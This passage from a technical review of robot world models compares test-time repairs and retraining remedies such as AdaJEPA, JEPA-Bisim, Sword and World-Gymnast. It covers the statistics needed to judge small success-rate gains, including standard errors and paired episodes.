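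A short recording from the new setting can show in advance whether a small correction is likely to work. The test is to fit a simple linear correction to the prediction errors in half of the episodes and apply it to the other half. If the error clearly falls in the second half, the errors are consistent enough to learn. If it falls only in the half used for fitting, the model probably lacks an object or a rule. As in the earlier diagnostic tests, contact and free movement need separate checks.

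## Judging whether a repair worked and when retraining is needed

A robot may do better after a repair because the repair corrected the model's errors in the new scene. It may also do better by luck, because the planner got more time, or because the repair improves a weak model wherever it runs. Five checks help to tell these explanations apart:

1. Run the frozen and the repaired model on the same episodes, with the same settings and random seeds.
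2. Test the change at several strengths, from barely visible to severe.
3. Repeat the comparison in the familiar setting.
4. Time each decision, including the repair's own computation.
5. Compare planning success as well as prediction error.

Planner settings can matter more than the repair. When Toso and colleagues lengthened JEPA-Bisim's planning horizon from five steps to ten in a maze, success rose by 8 to 12 points on each of three backgrounds without any change to the model.

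Which model does better can depend on how much the scene changes. On Push-T with the original background, DINO-WM scored 48% and JEPA-Bisim 36%. Under a slight background change they did about equally well, at 38% and 36%. Under a large colour change, DINO-WM fell to 14% and JEPA-Bisim only to 32%.

Familiar scenes show whether the repair does harm there and how much of its benefit has nothing to do with the new scene. Wang and colleagues call AdaJEPA safe in familiar settings because it left a strong maze model's success almost unchanged. But 150 episodes per method can't rule out a loss of several points, and Mete and colleagues later found that AdaJEPA did worse than the frozen model in TwoRoom. A simple subtraction gives the part of the gain that belongs to the new scene:

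$$\text{specific gain} = (\text{repaired} - \text{frozen})_{\text{new}} - (\text{repaired} - \text{frozen})_{\text{familiar}}$$

AdaJEPA gained more on familiar block shapes than on new ones, so its gain on new shapes minus its gain on familiar shapes is negative. If the frozen model already succeeds 95% of the time in the familiar setting, the familiar gain can't exceed 5 points, which makes this difference overstate the repair's benefit on unfamiliar scenes.

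A fair comparison also has to account for computing time. OpTTA adds 45 milliseconds to each LeWorldModel replan, which a frozen model could use to search more candidates. But Wang and colleagues found that adapted models reached the goal in the same number of replans or fewer, so the total time can fall. In a moving scene, the time per decision matters more than the total.

Better predictions don't guarantee better plans. After Hansen and Wang fine-tuned their model on random actions, its rollouts on unseen tasks improved, but its planning score on those tasks fell from 0.276 to 0.228.

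### How large a gain has to be

A success rate from a limited number of episodes is partly luck. If the true rate is $p$ and the $n$ episodes are independent, the typical error in the measured rate (its standard error) is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A comparison involves two measured rates, so the error of the difference is about 1.4 times the error of one rate. The table gives both errors in percentage points at 50% success.

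| Episodes per method | Error of one rate | Error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 150 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 250 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

AdaJEPA's main tests use 150 episodes per condition, and those of Sandwich-Residuals use 250. At either sample size, a 2-point gain is less than half a standard error. Each method would need about 5,000 episodes for a gain that small to equal two standard errors.

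Running both models on the same episodes reduces the noise, because many episodes are easy or hopeless for both. Only the episodes with different outcomes count. If the repair fixes $f$ episodes and breaks $b$, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{f-b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{f+b}}{n}$$

With 250 episodes, a 2-point gain means five more successes. If the repair fixed 25 episodes and broke 20, the standard error of the gain is 2.7 points, so the gain could easily be luck. If it fixed five and broke none, the standard error is only 0.9 points. But when a repair with no real effect changes five episodes, all five change in the same direction one time in 16. So a 2-point gain over 250 episodes can't pass the usual 5% test, even with paired runs. Passing requires at least six fixed episodes and none broken.

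Pairing, or comparing the repaired and frozen models on the same episodes, helps less if the planner's random sampling changes many outcomes. Running the frozen model twice with different planner seeds shows how many outcomes change without any repair. Pairing also fails for methods such as JEPA-TTT, which, as Niu and colleagues point out, keep learning from one episode to the next, so the result of episode 80 depends on the 79 before it. It is fairer to run several complete sequences of episodes in different orders, count each sequence as one observation, and return to the familiar setting at the end to check for lasting harm.

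By these standards, only some published gains are secure. AdaJEPA's 25-point gain on new maze layouts is nearly five standard errors, while its 4.7-point gain with a lighter agent is about one. Results improved in seven of the eight comparisons with changed physics and stayed the same in the other, but the comparisons reuse the same few frozen runs, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be.

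When a user tries several versions and keeps the best, its score tends to overstate its true success rate. Suppose a user tests eight versions, each on its own 150 episodes and each with a true success rate of 50%. The best score will typically be about 6 points too high. Anyone who picks a predictor block or learning rate by trial therefore needs fresh episodes for the final comparison.

### The repairs side by side

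| Repair | What it changes | What it needs at run time | Tested on | Where it failed or falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReOI | Input image | Vision-language, segmentation and inpainting models | Unfamiliar still objects, real arm, ten trials | Can't handle moving objects or ones the robot must push |
| Frame rejection | Which images the model uses | A score for each new image | Noise, glare and blocked views in simulated driving | May discard real obstacles |
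| MEND | Predicted latent state | A small network trained on about 500 trajectories | Familiar navigation tasks only | Gains of 3% to 8%, no planning test |
| DREAMSTEER | Choice among a policy's proposals | A policy, a scoring network and 13 seconds per decision | New laboratory, real arm | Executes the best option even if all are bad |
| AdaJEPA | A few encoder and predictor layers | The latest five transitions | New shapes, image corruption, colours, mazes, mild physics changes | Red block, TwoRoom |
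| OpTTA | Predictor layers, optionally the encoder | Recent transitions and the planner's candidates | Same kinds of change, except new maze layouts | Red block, TwoRoom |
| AdaWorldPolicy | Small added matrices | The image after each executed action | Textures, light and colours, real arm | Recovered at most 23% of the loss on Push-T |
| Adding the last miss | Next prediction | One transition | Hidden forces and faulty joints, also present in training | Contact, faults that scale the action |
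| Sandwich-Residuals | Inputs and outputs of the predictor | The latest five transitions | 28 conditions in mazes and Push-T, plus a simulated arm | Red block, no clear gain on the arm |
| ReDRAW | Predictor's output scores | 10,000 to 40,000 recorded steps and policy training | Wind, torque, reversed controls, one real wheeled robot | Can overfit with 10,000 steps |

The largest gap in the table is unseen combinations, since no test covers a case like Avoid-T. AdaJEPA and Sandwich-Residuals learn from one-step errors, which were small on Avoid-T even when planning failed, so these methods may have little to correct there. They look more promising on Stack-T, where the predictor itself was wrong.

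Nobody has tested a heavier Push-T block, although it is a natural case for learning from the robot's own pushes. The methods that update or correct a planner's model from its last few transitions have been tested only in simulation. ReOI, DREAMSTEER, AdaWorldPolicy and ReDRAW have real-robot tests, but each used a single robot or a few tasks. Nobody has tested sensible combinations of repairs either, such as repainting a red block grey and then adapting the predictor to its weight.

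### Remedies that train the model again

**New backgrounds.** JEPA-Bisim's added encoder, which places scenes with similar futures close together, turns each patch's 384 numbers into 32. Together these form a latent state $w$. The encoder trains jointly with a new predictor, and training pushes the distances between latent states toward

$$\|w - w'\| \approx \gamma\,\|T(w,a) - T(w',a')\|$$

where $T$ is the predictor and $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. A second term prevents collapse but exempts the direction of greatest variation, which mostly encodes the background.

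The researchers compared this with randomising backgrounds by changing the colour or adding a gradient in 40% of DINO-WM's maze training data. The table gives success rates in percent, calculated from their reported relative losses, with 50 episodes per entry.

| Background | Maze, DINO-WM | Maze, randomised | Maze, JEPA-Bisim | Push-T, DINO-WM | Push-T, JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 82 | 78 | 48 | 36 |
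| Slight change | 72 | 82 | 80 | 38 | 36 |
| Colour gradient | 60 | 82 | 76 | 38 | 36 |
| Large colour change | 56 | 68 | 86 | 14 | 32 |
| Large colour gradient | 48 | 64 | 78 | 24 | 32 |
| Moving distractors | 78 | 82 | 82 | 12 | 30 |

Randomised backgrounds protected the model fully against mild changes but only partly against large ones, including a strong gradient outside the range used in training. JEPA-Bisim held up under all these changes. Its improvement from 78% to 86% under a large colour change is a difference of only four episodes and probably due to chance. The Push-T models scored low because they were trained on only 1,000 samples, and there is no Push-T result for randomised backgrounds. Pretrained features also matter, since the maze model lost 29% of its success on average when its encoder was trained from scratch.

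**Restyled training images.** *Sword* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to change the lighting, colours, tabletop and robot arm in the training videos, as well as the background, while depth maps and object outlines keep the geometry fixed. Sword also gradually replaces true past frames with the model's own stored predictions, so that training resembles a rollout. The tests use LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

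The comparison model, WoVR, has the same video backbone and training set as Sword. On ordinary scenes, their LPIPS image errors were close, at 0.11 for Sword and 0.13 for WoVR. On a mixed set, where half of the episodes were restyled in ways absent from training, the errors were 0.20 for Sword and 0.39 for WoVR. If the unaltered half scored as usual, the errors on the restyled half were about 0.29 and 0.65. Sword therefore reduces the damage from restyling by more than half but doesn't remove it.

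The contribution of each of Sword's components is harder to judge. In one table, the full model scores 111 for video quality on the mixed set (lower is better). In another, it scores 87, and the version without stored predictions scores 111. The evaluation run therefore seems to affect the score as much as removing stored predictions does.

Gao and colleagues also trained a robot policy inside each world model. At one point in training, the policy from Sword succeeded 58.6% of the time and the one from WoVR 49.2%. These rates would fit 75 and 63 successes in 128 attempts each, in which case the gap would be about one and a half standard errors, though Gao and colleagues report that Sword's policy led throughout training. The test used ordinary scenes, so it doesn't show that Sword improves control in restyled ones. The project used roughly 13,000 hours of A100 graphics card time.

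Hansen and Wang trained each part of their model for another 30,000 steps, rebalancing the sampling so that examples came evenly from all tasks. On the 200 training tasks, rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels relative to a still frame. On the ten unseen tasks, rollouts didn't improve (−12.52 against −12.44), though the action ratio rose from 1.12 to 1.29. Rebalancing makes better use of existing data but can't supply scenes that the data lack.

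For new environments, Hansen and Wang fine-tuned the encoder, decoder and predictor on 50 trajectories per task, from ten unseen and ten familiar tasks. They varied who or what chose the actions. In the "curiosity" condition, the planner targeted states with the highest round-trip residual, one of their warning signals.

| Source of recordings | Rollout against still frame, unseen (dB) | Planning score, unseen | Planning score, familiar |
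|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −12.5 | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Robot does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.390 | 0.308 |

Fine-tuning on data from any of the sources made the rollouts far better, but only data from purposeful behaviour improved planning on unseen tasks. Random recordings may have hurt planning because the planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions. Each planning score averages three episodes per task. On familiar tasks, using all the sources scored 0.076 below using human play alone, so gaps of that size may be noise. Curiosity's lead over no fine-tuning on unseen tasks is even smaller. A real robot would also need safeguards before it sought out the states its model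 predicts least well.

The fine-tuning would take about six days on one H100 graphics card at the speed of the original training. The scores cover 20 tasks, so it's unclear whether the model got worse on the other 190.

**Alternating model and policy training.** In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on videos of a real robot arm generated by a world model, with a vision-language model judging each attempt. They then ran the policy on the arm to collect about 100 trajectories for each of four tasks, fine-tuned the world model for 120,000 steps and trained the policy in it again. Success at closing a drawer rose from 62% to 95%. They report no success rates for the other three tasks after this update.

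There is little evidence that updating the world model caused the gain. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues left the world model unchanged and trained the policy from only the first image and instruction of each test scene. Drawer closing rose from 62% to 100%, but performance on other tasks generally got worse. They also added distracting objects to the training images, which raised success from 74% to 78%, measured inside the world model and not on the robot. They acknowledge that the method can't start from an image far from the world model's training data, and an image of an unfamiliar scene may be that far away.

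| Remedy | Shifts with evidence | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-Bisim | Backgrounds, moving distractors | New encoder stage and predictor | Weaker on ordinary Push-T, no physics test |
| Randomised backgrounds | Mild background changes | New training run with altered images | Large changes, no Push-T test |
| Sword | Restyled images | About 13,000 GPU hours for the project | No control test in restyled scenes |
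| Rebalanced sampling | None (helps familiar tasks) | 30,000 more steps per part | Unseen tasks |
| 50-trajectory fine-tuning | New simulated environments | 50 recordings per task, several GPU days | Three planning episodes per task |
| World-Gymnast | One real drawer task | About 100 recordings per task, then model and policy training | Scenes far from the training data |

### Signs that a repair at run time won't be enough

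**The encoder loses task-relevant detail.** One test is to photograph the scene, move the block by the smallest distance that matters to the task, and photograph it again. If the two latent states are no further apart than those of two photographs of an unchanged scene, no correction after the encoder can recover the block's position. If editing the image before encoding doesn't fix this, the encoder needs training on more varied images.

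AdaJEPA and Sandwich-Residuals start every episode from the original model, so the robot always chooses its first push using an uncorrected prediction. If that push could do damage, such as knocking over a glass, the robot needs a correction that lasts between episodes or a model that has trained on the new physics.

**Success levels off too low.** If success stops rising after a few updates and the remaining errors follow no simple pattern, the model probably hasn't learned some object or rule in the scene. New recordings that include the missing object or type of contact are then more useful than further updates. If the repaired model also performs poorly in familiar scenes, the base model is weak, and more ordinary training data may help most.

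If most decisions trigger a warning and the robot keeps stopping or falling back to a safe action, it is outside the range where its model is useful, even if the few other actions it takes succeed.

If planning fails while predictions are accurate, the first thing to check is whether the planner's cost function ranks real outcomes correctly, because retraining the predictor won't fix a poor one.

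The number of runs needed to check a repair also affects whether to retrain. Comparing a frozen model with a repaired one on 150 paired episodes takes 300 runs, six times the number of recordings per task that Hansen and Wang used for fine-tuning. On a real robot, a user who needs that many runs to confirm a small gain has already collected enough data to try fine-tuning, provided that some episodes are held out for the final test.
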